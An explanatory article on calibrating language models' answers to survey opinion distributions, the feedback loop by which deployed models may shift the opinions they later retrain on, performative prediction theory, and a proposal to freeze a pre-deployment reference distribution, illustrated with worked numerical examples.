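# Anchoring a language model's picture of public opinion to data from before its deployment

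## Calibrating a language model to public opinion

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and people ask them questions that have no single correct answer, such as how much a government should spend on schools. A model can give everyone the same answer to such a question, or its answers can vary in the same proportions as people's own answers. Since about 2023, a line of research has tried to make models match those proportions.

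An *opinion distribution* is the share of a population that holds each answer to a question. A *reference distribution* is the opinion distribution that developers train or test a model to match. *Opinion calibration* is the agreement between the reference distribution and the distribution of the model's answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) and much of the later literature call this agreement distributional alignment.

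Once many people use a language model, it may change the opinions it is supposed to match. If it does, a developer who surveys the public again and retrains the model will mistake some of the model's own influence for independent public opinion. One possible remedy is to keep using a reference distribution from before the model was deployed. Whether this works, and what its drawbacks are once opinion has changed for other reasons, depends a good deal on how calibration is done in practice.

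### One survey question in numbers

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reproduces a question from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US respondents. Pew asked what priority people would give to more education spending if they were deciding what the federal government should do for future generations. The table compares the human response shares with a model's, which are invented for the example.

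| Answer | People (%) | Model (%) | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top priority | 53.8 | 80 | 53.8 | 80 | 26.2 |
| Important, but not top | 34.0 | 15 | 87.8 | 95 | 7.2 |
| Lower priority | 8.2 | 4 | 96.0 | 99 | 3.0 |
| Should not be done | 3.9 | 1 | 99.9 | 100 | rounding only |

The usual measure for answers that fall in an order is the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest amount of share that one would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, with each point of share counted once for every step it travels. The running totals give it directly. The gaps add up to 36.4 percentage points, or 0.364 of a step per answer. Dividing by the three steps between the ends of the scale gives 0.12, on a range where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means that all the people sit at one end and all the model's answers at the other.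 In symbols, for *n* ordered answers:

distance = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ |running total of model − running total of people|

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) subtracts this figure from 1 and calls the result an alignment score, which here would be 0.88.

Meister and colleagues use a simpler measure, total variation, which ignores the order of the answers. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in share. For the table it comes to 0.26, so about a quarter of the model's answers would have to change. If a second model moved 26.2 points from "top priority" to "should not be done", its total variation would also be 0.26, but its Wasserstein distance would be 0.26 instead of 0.12, because those answers would have moved the whole length of the scale. Some studies don't divide by the number of steps, so Wasserstein figures are safe to compare only within a study.

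*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, applying Pew's statistical weights before computing any response shares. The weights correct for how Pew drew its sample and for people who did not respond, so the reference distribution is itself an estimate.

### Three readings of one model

Researchers have settled on three ways to get a distribution of answers from a model, since they can't poll it the way Pew polls people. They can give the model a question with lettered options and read off its token probabilities, the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token (a word or word fragment). They can ask the question many times and count the answers, which is called repeated sampling. Or they can ask the model to write out percentages for the whole population, which is called a stated distribution.

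Meister and colleagues measured GPT-4 in all three ways on questions about politics, cross-national values and taste in books, and the results differed widely. Instead of repeating each question, they asked once for a string of 30 sampled answers. GPT-4's average total variation from the human shares was 0.229 for the stated distribution, 0.278 for the string of samples and 0.550 for the token probabilities. The token probabilities did worse than an equal split among the options, which would have scored 0.363 without using a model.

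A small test in the same study shows that lack of knowledge does not explain that result. The researchers told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were still badly wrong, while the strings of flips the models wrote and the percentages they stated were much closer to the coin's bias.

A better explanation is the training that developers give a model after the first round of training on text, which yields a *base model*. This post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and to produce answers that human raters prefer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economics. For sampling, each model replied in free text as if to an interviewer, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The base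 models came closer to the human shares every time. With the largest pair, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, total variation was 0.274 before post-training and 0.427 after. When the models were asked for percentages instead, the order reversed, with 0.223 for the base model and 0.185 for the post-trained one. The smallest pair was a slight exception to this reversal. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stated percentages, did best of all at 0.142.

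Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training narrows a model to a single character, a helpful assistant, who is good at estimating what other people think but poor at talking like a variety of them. They leave open the possibility that post-training makes outputs less varied without involving any character. Under either explanation, a model can have fairly accurate information about public opinion and still give nearly everyone the same answer.

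Liu and colleagues found that, averaged over three models, the most likely answer by token probability differed from the top answer in the stated distribution on 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running cross-national study. They also measured how evenly the answers were spread, on a scale from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (perfectly even). Across six models and three other sets of questions, people's answers scored 0.75, stated distributions 0.85 and token probabilities 0.32. Stated distributions that are too even can make a model look more accurate than it is. Mongolia appeared to be one Olmo model's second-best match among the 66 countries and regions in the survey, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers happen to be spread nearly evenly, and so were the model's guesses.

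To judge a model's influence, the most relevant measurement is the one closest to what users receive. When a person asks a chatbot about school spending, the percentages it could have given have no effect unless it includes them in its answer. *Presented opinion* here means the share that the model's answers give to a view. It is harder to measure than any of the figures above, since people seldom ask multiple-choice questions and a prose reply can give several views different weight.

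### Training on survey shares

Prompting alone does not close the gap, so researchers have turned to fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, built a dataset named SubPOP from 3,362 survey questions, with about 70,000 pairings of a group and that group's answer shares. Each training example describes a group, for instance people living in the American South, and poses a question with lettered options. The training procedure reads the model's token probabilities for the letters and compares them with the group's survey shares by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

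Σ *p*(answer) × log [ *p*(answer) / *q*(answer) ]

Here *p* is the share of people who chose an answer, and *q* is the probability the model gives it. The sum is zero only when the two distributions match, and it grows fastest when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. The procedure then adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the sum and moves on to the next example.

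On questions about topics absent from the training set, training reduced the Wasserstein distance between Llama-3-70B's answers and human responses to 0.094, from 0.138 with the best prompt. Giving every option an equal share would produce a distance of 0.178. Two samples of human respondents from the same survey differ by 0.031, which is about as low as any model could be expected to get. Across four models, training reduced the distance by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternative, and the improvement carried over to questions from another organisation's survey and to age groups left out of the training data. These were all base models, though, and each prompt named a group, whereas a general assistant has been through post-training and usually has little information about who is asking.

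Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, come closer to that case, using four small instruction-following models and three large surveys. They calculate how often two independently drawn answers would match, then divide the model's rate by the human rate. In the education example, two random people agree about 41% of the time and two of the invented model's answers match about 66% of the time, a ratio of 1.6. Before fine-tuning, three of the four real models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on less data could do harm. The model that began closest to the human level at first became much less varied and only later recovered.

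Skobelev and colleagues' ratio measures only variety, so a model that swapped the shares of "top priority" and "should not be done" would have a perfect ratio and a badly wrong picture of the public. They prove that a model sufficiently close to the human distribution must also have close to the human level of variety, but the converse is false.

A less expensive method leaves the model unchanged and fits a regression that maps its output shares onto human ones. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) found that this raised alignment by 16.3% on average. The method helps with forecasting polls but doesn't change the answers a chatbot gives. Changing the model itself can have side effects. Jo fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on Pew questions, which cut its mean Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on unseen questions,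 but a version that Jo calibrated on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

Little of this work takes dates into account. Skobelev and colleagues use General Social Survey answers collected from 1972 to 2024, but do not include the interview year among the traits that describe their groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues compare models whose training text runs to 2024 or 2025 with a survey from 2019, and say it is unclear whether such models reflect the opinions of one period or a blend of several. Calibrating a model to the public opinion of a given year would first require separating the data by year.

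### Where the aim comes from, and what OpenAI and Anthropic want instead

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this aim *distributional pluralism*. A model has this property, relative to a population, if it is as likely to give any particular response to a prompt as that population is. The paper compares it with two alternatives. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and a *steerable* model takes on a particular perspective when asked.

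They recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations and piloting surveys. For giving advice, which is closest to the everyday use of a chatbot, they favour Overton pluralism. They also note that a distributional model will reproduce harmful opinions in proportion along with the rest, and that it is not obvious which population a general-purpose system should match.

The large laboratories' published guidance on contested questions is closer to the Overton idea. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the public Model Spec, which it last reorganised on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company kept a firm rule that models approach questions objectively. Users and developers may explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks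 a person would like to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi quotes one of the document's examples, in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. OpenAI prefers a reply that gives both the supporters' and the critics' case, and marks as bad a reply that is slanted without saying so.

Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information on political questions, avoid volunteering political opinions, and try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. In a 2026 statement on elections, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

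None of these aims involves matching answers to survey shares, and some conflict with it. If a public splits 70 to 30, equal depth means presenting two cases of about the same length and quality, whereas a calibrated model would take the majority side in seven conversations out of ten. OpenAI does consult the public, but on how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

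Researchers have shown that language models can be partly calibrated to surveys, but neither company lists this among its aims. The problem of influence also affects models that nobody tried to calibrate, because any model trained on recent text and recent human ratings absorbs something of current opinion, whether or not its developers meant it to.

### The loop, and the proposal to freeze the reference

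Suppose that 60% of a population would favour some policy if no model influenced them. This is the *unassisted opinion*. A model then goes into use, and its answers favour the policy 70% of the time. People who consult it move a tenth of the way towards what they read, so a pollster now finds 61% in favour, which is the *observed opinion*. Sorensen and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated model answers shifted users' judgments, but the size of the shift here is invented.

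The extra point then travels back to the developer by several routes. People write posts, reviews and articles that express their changed views, and this text enters the next model's training data. Some of them work as raters and prefer answers that agree with what they now think. Others respond to surveys, and those surveys supply the shares for the next round of fine-tuning and the benchmark for testing it. The developer retrains, and the new model learns 61% as the public's opinion. Nothing in that figure marks one of its points as the previous model's doing. The new model answers more people, and the cycle repeats. (The theory of performative prediction calls the point at which such a cycle settles down performative stability.)

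The proposal is to break the feedback loop by fixing the reference distribution. A developer would take a *snapshot* of survey results from before the model's deployment, then train and test every later version against those same shares. In the example, the target would stay at 60% through every round of retraining. No published study appears to have tested this directly, so the case for or against it has to rest on related research into the mathematics of predictions that alter their own outcomes, persuasion experiments, and how fast opinion changes without a model's influence.

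Freezing the reference is a much smaller step than freezing the model. If a developer stopped updating a model, it would not learn its own influence on public opinion, but it would also lack information about later elections, laws and scientific results. Under the proposal, each new version still trains on new text and gains new abilities, and only the target shares for opinion questions stay fixed. The result is an awkward mixture of current facts and an older picture of what people think about them.

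The loop also differs from *model collapse*, a better-known hazard of retraining. Skobelev and colleagues, citing Shumailov and colleagues (2024), describe model collapse as the disappearance of rare cases at the edges of the original distribution when developers repeatedly fit models to text that models generated. Each generation is an imperfect sample of the one before, and whatever the sample misses is lost. This can happen without people, whereas the opinion loop works by changing people's views. A developer could guard against model collapse by removing all machine-written text from the training data, but the opinion loop would continue because people whose views have shifted describe their new views in their own words.

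## Predictions that change what they predict

Social scientists argued about such loops long before language models existed. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) opens with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He argued that a forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would change the outcome.

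Election polls raise the same difficulty. Voters who read that one party is ahead may move towards it (a bandwagon effect) or towards the party that is behind (an underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are. If either effect is real, publishing a perfect estimate can shift votes and make the estimate wrong.

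### A forecast that comes true after publication

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Voters like to back a winner, so each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to the candidate's result. If a pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 56%, and if the pollster publishes 56%, the candidate gets 56.2%. The only forecast that comes true is 56.25%, which adds 1.25 points to the original 55. If voters favour underdogs instead, and each point takes away a fifth of a point, the forecast that comes true is about 54.2%.

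Two 1954 papers showed that such a number exists under much more general conditions. Herbert Simon's paper was about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was about prices. Let R(P) be the result when a forecaster publishes P. The forecast comes true if R(P) = P, and mathematicians call such a P a fixed point of R.

The result can't be below a published forecast of 0% or above one of 100%. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, the result must therefore equal the forecast for at least one value from 0% to 100%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner picture R as a pencil line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which must cross the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper. For several connected quantities, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used.

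None of this identifies the number the forecaster should publish. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding that number requires full knowledge of R, including how much people believe the forecast. In the bandwagon example, a pollster who thought the effect was twice its real size would publish 58.3%, but the result would be 56.7%. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that a correct prediction "conceptually" exists in most self-defeating cases.

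Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon misapplied Brouwer's theorem, because the real burden of the proof is not mathematical. That objection has some force, since whether R is continuous depends on how voters behave, and no theorem in topology can establish it.

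It is also possible for many different forecasts to each come true if made public. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Among trackers who fully believe a forecast, a public prediction can come true even if the forecaster had no correct private one. At the extreme, R(P) = P for every P, and every forecast is correct. This would be the worst case for a model of public opinion, because any answer it gave would match the surveys, and the match would not be evidence of what people would have thought without the model.

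### Fitting a model to data that it has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extended the 1954 problem from a pollster who picks one number to a developer who fits a model's many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, to a set of examples. The developer fits them again when new examples arrive. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

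Their main device is the *distribution map*. In ordinary machine learning, examples come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when a developer deploys the model with parameters θ. Each model has its own, and the developer can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model's error on a single example z. The *performative risk* is a model's average error on the data that its own deployment brings about:

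PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ)

*Sensitivity* describes how strongly the data respond to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × (distance between θ and θ′)

W is the Wasserstein distance used in the school-spending example, but not divided by the number of steps. If ε is 0, the model has no effect on the data, and the theory reduces to ordinary machine learning.

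Retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ(current))

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A developer can check for stability by collecting data under the current model and testing whether any other model would fit those data better. Checking for optimality is harder, because each alternative has to be judged on the data it would produce, which nobody can see without deploying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it.

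### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts a chance of heads of ½ + θX, so its only parameter is the slope θ. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the chance of heads.

Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Before there is any model, heads comes up 70% of the time when X is +1, and a developer who fits a model to those tosses gets a slope of 0.2. Deployment then raises the chance of heads to 72%. Retraining on the new tosses gives a slope of 0.22, the following round gives 0.222, and the sequence settles at μ/(1 − ε), or 0.2222. That is the stable model. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk works out at

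PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25. That is the optimal model.

Each model's risk has two parts. If heads has a true chance *p*, even a forecaster who knows *p* exactly still has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. If the forecast differs from *p*, the square of the difference is added to that error. The percentages in the table are for X = +1, and the case X = −1 mirrors them.

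| Model | Slope | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Unavoidable error | Error from the gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to pre-deployment data | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2016 | 0.0004 | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 | 0 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.1994 | 0.0006 | 0.2000 |

The optimal model has the lowest total error even though its forecast is further from the true chance of heads than the other two models' forecasts. Its error is lower because its exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from 50%, which makes the tosses easier to predict. The error of the model fitted to pre-deployment data also falls slightly, from 0.2100 on the original tosses to 0.2020 after deployment, although the model itself has not changed.

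Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two sources of success *learning*, which means reducing error on the data as they stand, and *steering*, which means shifting the data to where error is lower. The optimal model's error on the pre-deployment tosses would be 0.2125, which is worse than 0.2100, but steering then lowers it by 0.0125. A developer who compared these models by their error after deployment would choose the one that moves the coin furthest. Similarly, a model that pushed a divided public towards agreement would make that public easier to predict, and its measured error could fall for that reason alone.

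A calibrated forecast offers no better protection. Of the events to which such a forecast gives a 70% chance, 70% occur. (This sense of "calibrated" differs from the one in opinion calibration.) In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) returned to the question of 1954 and proved that algorithms can find calibrated predictors efficiently, however people react. The result assumes that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts affect only the outcomes, not the features. For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo also proved that these predictors are performatively stable but can explain none of the variation in outcomes and can have the highest possible performative risk.

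Suppose a forecast is completely self-fulfilling, so that an event occurs with whatever probability the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces a 50% chance, the event occurs half the time. The forecast is calibrated, but its squared error is 0.25, the worst any announcement could produce. If the forecaster announces 100%, the event always occurs, so the forecast is also calibrated, but its error is zero. New data would match whichever number the forecaster announced first.

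### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable slope to a tenth of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way under three conditions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in the parameters at a rate of at least γ everywhere, like a bowl with no flat stretch. It must be β-smooth, meaning that its slope in the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the example. And the distribution map must be ε-sensitive, with ε less than γ/β. Retraining then converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most

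ρ = εβ/γ

For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is 0.1.

To see why, take two models that are a distance *d* apart. By sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any given point then differs by at most βε*d* between the two sets of data. One average loss has zero slope at its lowest point, so the other has a slope of at most βε*d* there. That other loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so its lowest point is at most βε*d*/γ away. Retraining therefore turns a distance of *d* into at most ρ*d*. If ρ is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

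Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is not met. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weak the influence is. In their example, the loss is proportional to *y*θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome *y* equals εθ. Retraining picks −1 after any positive θ and +1 after any negative θ, so it alternates between the two forever. Retraining can fail in the same way if the loss is strongly convex but not smooth. It can also fail if the outcome is too sensitive to the forecast. With squared error and an outcome that is always twice the forecast, for example, each round of retraining doubles the forecast.

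Sudden jumps in the response are worse, because there may be no stable model to find. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Such thresholds are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which help students whose predicted score falls below a threshold. Students' chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

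Chatbots may have thresholds too, since post-trained models tend to give nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose the public would split evenly on a question without a model's influence, the model gives every user the answer it estimates to be more common, and people move a tenth of the way towards that answer. If the model starts with "yes", 55% of people answer "yes" in the next survey, and retraining confirms the model's answer. If it starts with "no", 45% do, and retraining confirms "no". Both outcomes are stable, and chance in the first round determines which one occurs.

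The theorem does not apply directly to a language model, because the loss is not convex in a neural network's parameters. It fits simplified cases better, such as a model that presents a single share and is scored by squared error.

Where the theorem does apply, Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The two kinds of model are therefore close together when influence is weak, as with the coin's slopes of 0.222 and 0.25, but they can be far apart when it is strong, and retraining may then not converge to either.

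### What the results of 2026 add

When predictions strongly influence outcomes, methods other than retraining can also struggle to find a stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding one becomes PPAD-hard once ρ is even slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. It includes finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The hardness remains even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model. They also proved that any method can need exponentially many rounds of fitting in the worst case. The gap between knowing that a solution exists and finding it, which troubled the forecasters of 1954, is therefore much wider for models with many parameters.

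Farina and Perdomo avoid this result by allowing a *mixture* instead of a single model. The developer keeps several models and draws one at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data that the mixture produced.

Their proof relies on online learning, in which a learner chooses a model, sees its loss on new data, and chooses again. *Regret* is the total loss of the models the learner used, minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round towards zero, even if an opponent picks the data after seeing each model. A public that reacts to the model can be no worse than such an opponent, so the guarantee still holds. After *T* rounds, an equal mixture of all the models used so far is stable to within the average regret, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*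 for convex losses and roughly 1/*T* for strongly convex ones.

This removes the sensitivity condition, so people may react as strongly and abruptly as they like, and it requires only ordinary convexity instead of strong convexity. But the developer has to randomise, and the version of retraining that Farina and Perdomo analyse fits each model to all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch. In the threshold example, starting from a forecast of 0, that version gives 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching the optimal forecast of ½. Ordinary retraining would keep alternating between 0 and 1.

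The guarantee also covers several developers whose models influence the same public, as long as each uses a no-regret algorithm. Earlier results for that case required the developers' combined influence to be small, a condition that is harder to meet as the number of developers grows. Farina and Perdomo also extend the guarantee, with a suitably changed definition of stability, to data that depend on every model deployed so far or that drift for outside reasons. Hardt, also in 2026, describes conditions under which retraining in such settings converges to stable signals in the data.

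Convexity is harder to drop. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a non-convex loss for which every possible mixture falls short of stability by at least ¼. Their main result is a new algorithm that needs about *d* × log(1/*a*) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters and *a* is the permitted shortfall from stability. For small models, this is far fewer deployments than before. But a language model has billions of parameters, and they estimate that a large platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss meets the older conditions, averaging the parameters of the algorithm's mixture gives a single stable model.

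### Where a frozen model fits

A developer can also keep a model constant by not retraining it. In the coin example, a frozen model keeps its slope of 0.2 and forecasts 70% while heads comes up 72% of the time. It is not performatively stable, because a single round of retraining would move its slope to 0.22. In general, a frozen model is performatively stable only if deploying it leaves the best fit unchanged, as when ε is 0. Retraining every round against a frozen reference distribution has the same result here, because the pre-deployment tosses always give a slope of 0.2.

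Freezing has the highest performative risk of the three choices in the table. But performative risk measures how well a model predicts the altered coin. A developer who wants to know the coin's own bias, which corresponds to unassisted opinion, would reverse the ranking. The frozen slope of 0.2 is exactly right for that purpose, while the stable slope is too high by 0.022 and the optimal slope by 0.05. Neither stability nor optimality measures how accurately a model estimates μ. Freezing protects only that estimate, though, and the coin still comes up heads 72% of the time as long as the model stays in use.

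## What freezing the reference distribution stops and what it leaves

Once a chatbot is in wide use, a snapshot from before its deployment is the developer's only direct record of unassisted opinion. The argument for freezing the reference distribution therefore runs like this:

1. People move towards the opinions that a language model presents to them.
2. Their changed opinions enter the data for later models.
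3. Training on those data makes the shift larger than one model alone would have made it.
4. A snapshot from before deployment keeps the changed opinions out of the next model.

There is only partial evidence that opinions shift and then return as data. The claim that errors compound holds only for errors that every round of training repeats. A snapshot keeps changed opinions out of the survey target, but it does little to keep them out of anything else.

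### Whether opinion moves, and whether the change comes back

Studies disagree on how much language models change people's opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated with a chatbot hardly changed their stated opinions, while the chatbot's stance moved substantially towards theirs. But *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with a model changed people's views, and others in which a model's help with writing shifted the opinions people expressed without their noticing.

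The debate result also raises a problem for any frozen target. The snapshot fixes only the opening answer, so a chatbot that starts out calibrated and then gives way to the user presents a different opinion by the end of the conversation.

No study appears to have traced a changed opinion from a user into a later model. The evidence is better for the last step of that process, in which human ratings alter a model's answers. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, made two copies of each of three open models. They trained one copy on the preferences of a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on the reverse. A simulated Democrat preferred whichever candidate answer had the most support among Democrats in Pew surveys. After training, the two copies chose different answers on 12% to 41%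 of 160 unseen questions, depending on the model. In all 15 runs, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

The researchers call this a stress test. With gentler training, the two models they tried differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, but the size of that share is unknown because they trained no pair of copies on the same mix of raters. A chatbot also probably changes its own users far less than Democrats differ from Republicans. So a model's own influence can travel by this route, but nobody has measured how much does.

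### Errors that repeat and errors made once

Whether the loop compounds a shift is partly a matter of arithmetic. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Let *s* be the unassisted opinion, *m* the presented opinion and *x* the observed opinion, each as the percentage in favour of some policy. The *influence strength*, *k*, is how far people move from their unassisted view towards what the model presents, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely):

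x = (1 − k)s + km

This has the same form as the setting in Lee and Zrnic (2026), *Partially Performative Prediction*, where the data are a weighted mixture of the public's response to the model and a source the model does not affect.

When a developer retrains, they measure *x* and fit the next model to it. Suppose each round of training adds the same error, the *training bias* *b*. The next *m* is then the last *x* plus *b*. A developer who freezes the reference fits every version to the snapshot, so *m* is always *s* + *b* if the snapshot was accurate.

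Suppose unassisted opinion *s* is 50, the model's influence *k* is 0.6, and the error *b* added in each round is 4 points. An influence of 0.6 is probably much too strong for a real chatbot, but it makes the mechanism easy to see. The first model presents 54, and observed opinion rises to 52.4. A model retrained on 52.4 presents 56.4, which moves opinion to 53.8. Each round passes on 60% of the previous error and adds 4 points, so the total error approaches 4 + 2.4 + 1.44 + …, or 10 points. With continued retraining, the model's presented figure *m* approaches 60 and observed opinion *x* approaches 56. The model is performatively stable at those values, although it overstates current opinion by 4 points and unassisted opinion by 10. Freezing the reference distribution holds *m* at 54 and *x* at 52.4.

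Now suppose that training adds no bias, but the pre-deployment survey happened to reach too many supporters and recorded 60 instead of 50. The first model presents 60, and *x* is 56. Freezing keeps both numbers there permanently. With retraining, new surveys replace the bad one and record 56, then 53.6, then 52.2, as opinion returns to 50.

| Round | Repeated error: *x* if retrained | Repeated error: *x* if frozen | One-off error: *x* if retrained | One-off error: *x* if frozen |
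|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 54.7 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| 4 | 55.2 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| In the end | 56.0 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 56.0 |

Freezing limits errors that recur every round but preserves errors made once. In the earlier example, a model made a one-off error by presenting 70%, which moved the public from 60% to 61%. If retraining adds no bias of its own, the next survey shows 60.1%, and the extra point fades. The loop keeps pushing opinion in one direction only if new errors keep entering it.

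Several of the known faults recur. Post-training narrows a model's answers each time a developer applies it, and a polling firm that misses the same people every year misstates opinion every year. Random sampling error is an intermediate case. If each survey has a standard error of 2 points, a frozen model keeps the error from its one survey. A retrained model's error tends to be a little larger at any given moment, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points at *k* = 0.6, but it changes from round to round and averages out.

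The benefit of freezing depends heavily on *k*. Freezing lowers the final *x* by *k*²*b*/(1 − *k*), which is 3.6 points in the example, where *k* is 0.6. If *k* is 0.1, the gain is only 0.04 of a point, because weak influence leaves little compounding to prevent. The snapshot's own error can cancel the gain. When that error points the same way as the training bias, freezing helps only if the error is smaller than *kb*/(1 − *k*). That limit is 6 points at *k* = 0.6 but less than half a point at *k* = 0.1, and few national polls are accurate to within half a point.

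### Why retraining can forget a bad start

Retraining recovers from the bad survey because people keep some opinion of their own. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a general version of this. Hardt uses *stable signal* for the part of an outcome that does not depend on the model. On a video platform, the stable signal might be a video's quality, as opposed to the extra viewing it gets because the platform expected it to do well and displayed it prominently. Let f* be the stable signal and f(t) the model's prediction after *t* rounds. Retraining with squared error then gives

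f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

Here α is the strength of the stable signal, β is the strength of the model's own effect on the outcome, and δ is the weight of a penalty on large predictions (a form of *regularisation*). Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every starting point if and only if |β| is less than 1 + δ.

The simple model without training bias is the case αf* = (1 − *k*)*s*, β = *k* and δ = 0. Each round multiplies the error by *k*, and the endpoint is exactly *s*. Strong influence slows convergence. Hardt considers clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on quality, and concludes that retraining still eventually settles on quality. With β = 0.9, though, a 10-point error takes 22 rounds to fall below one point.

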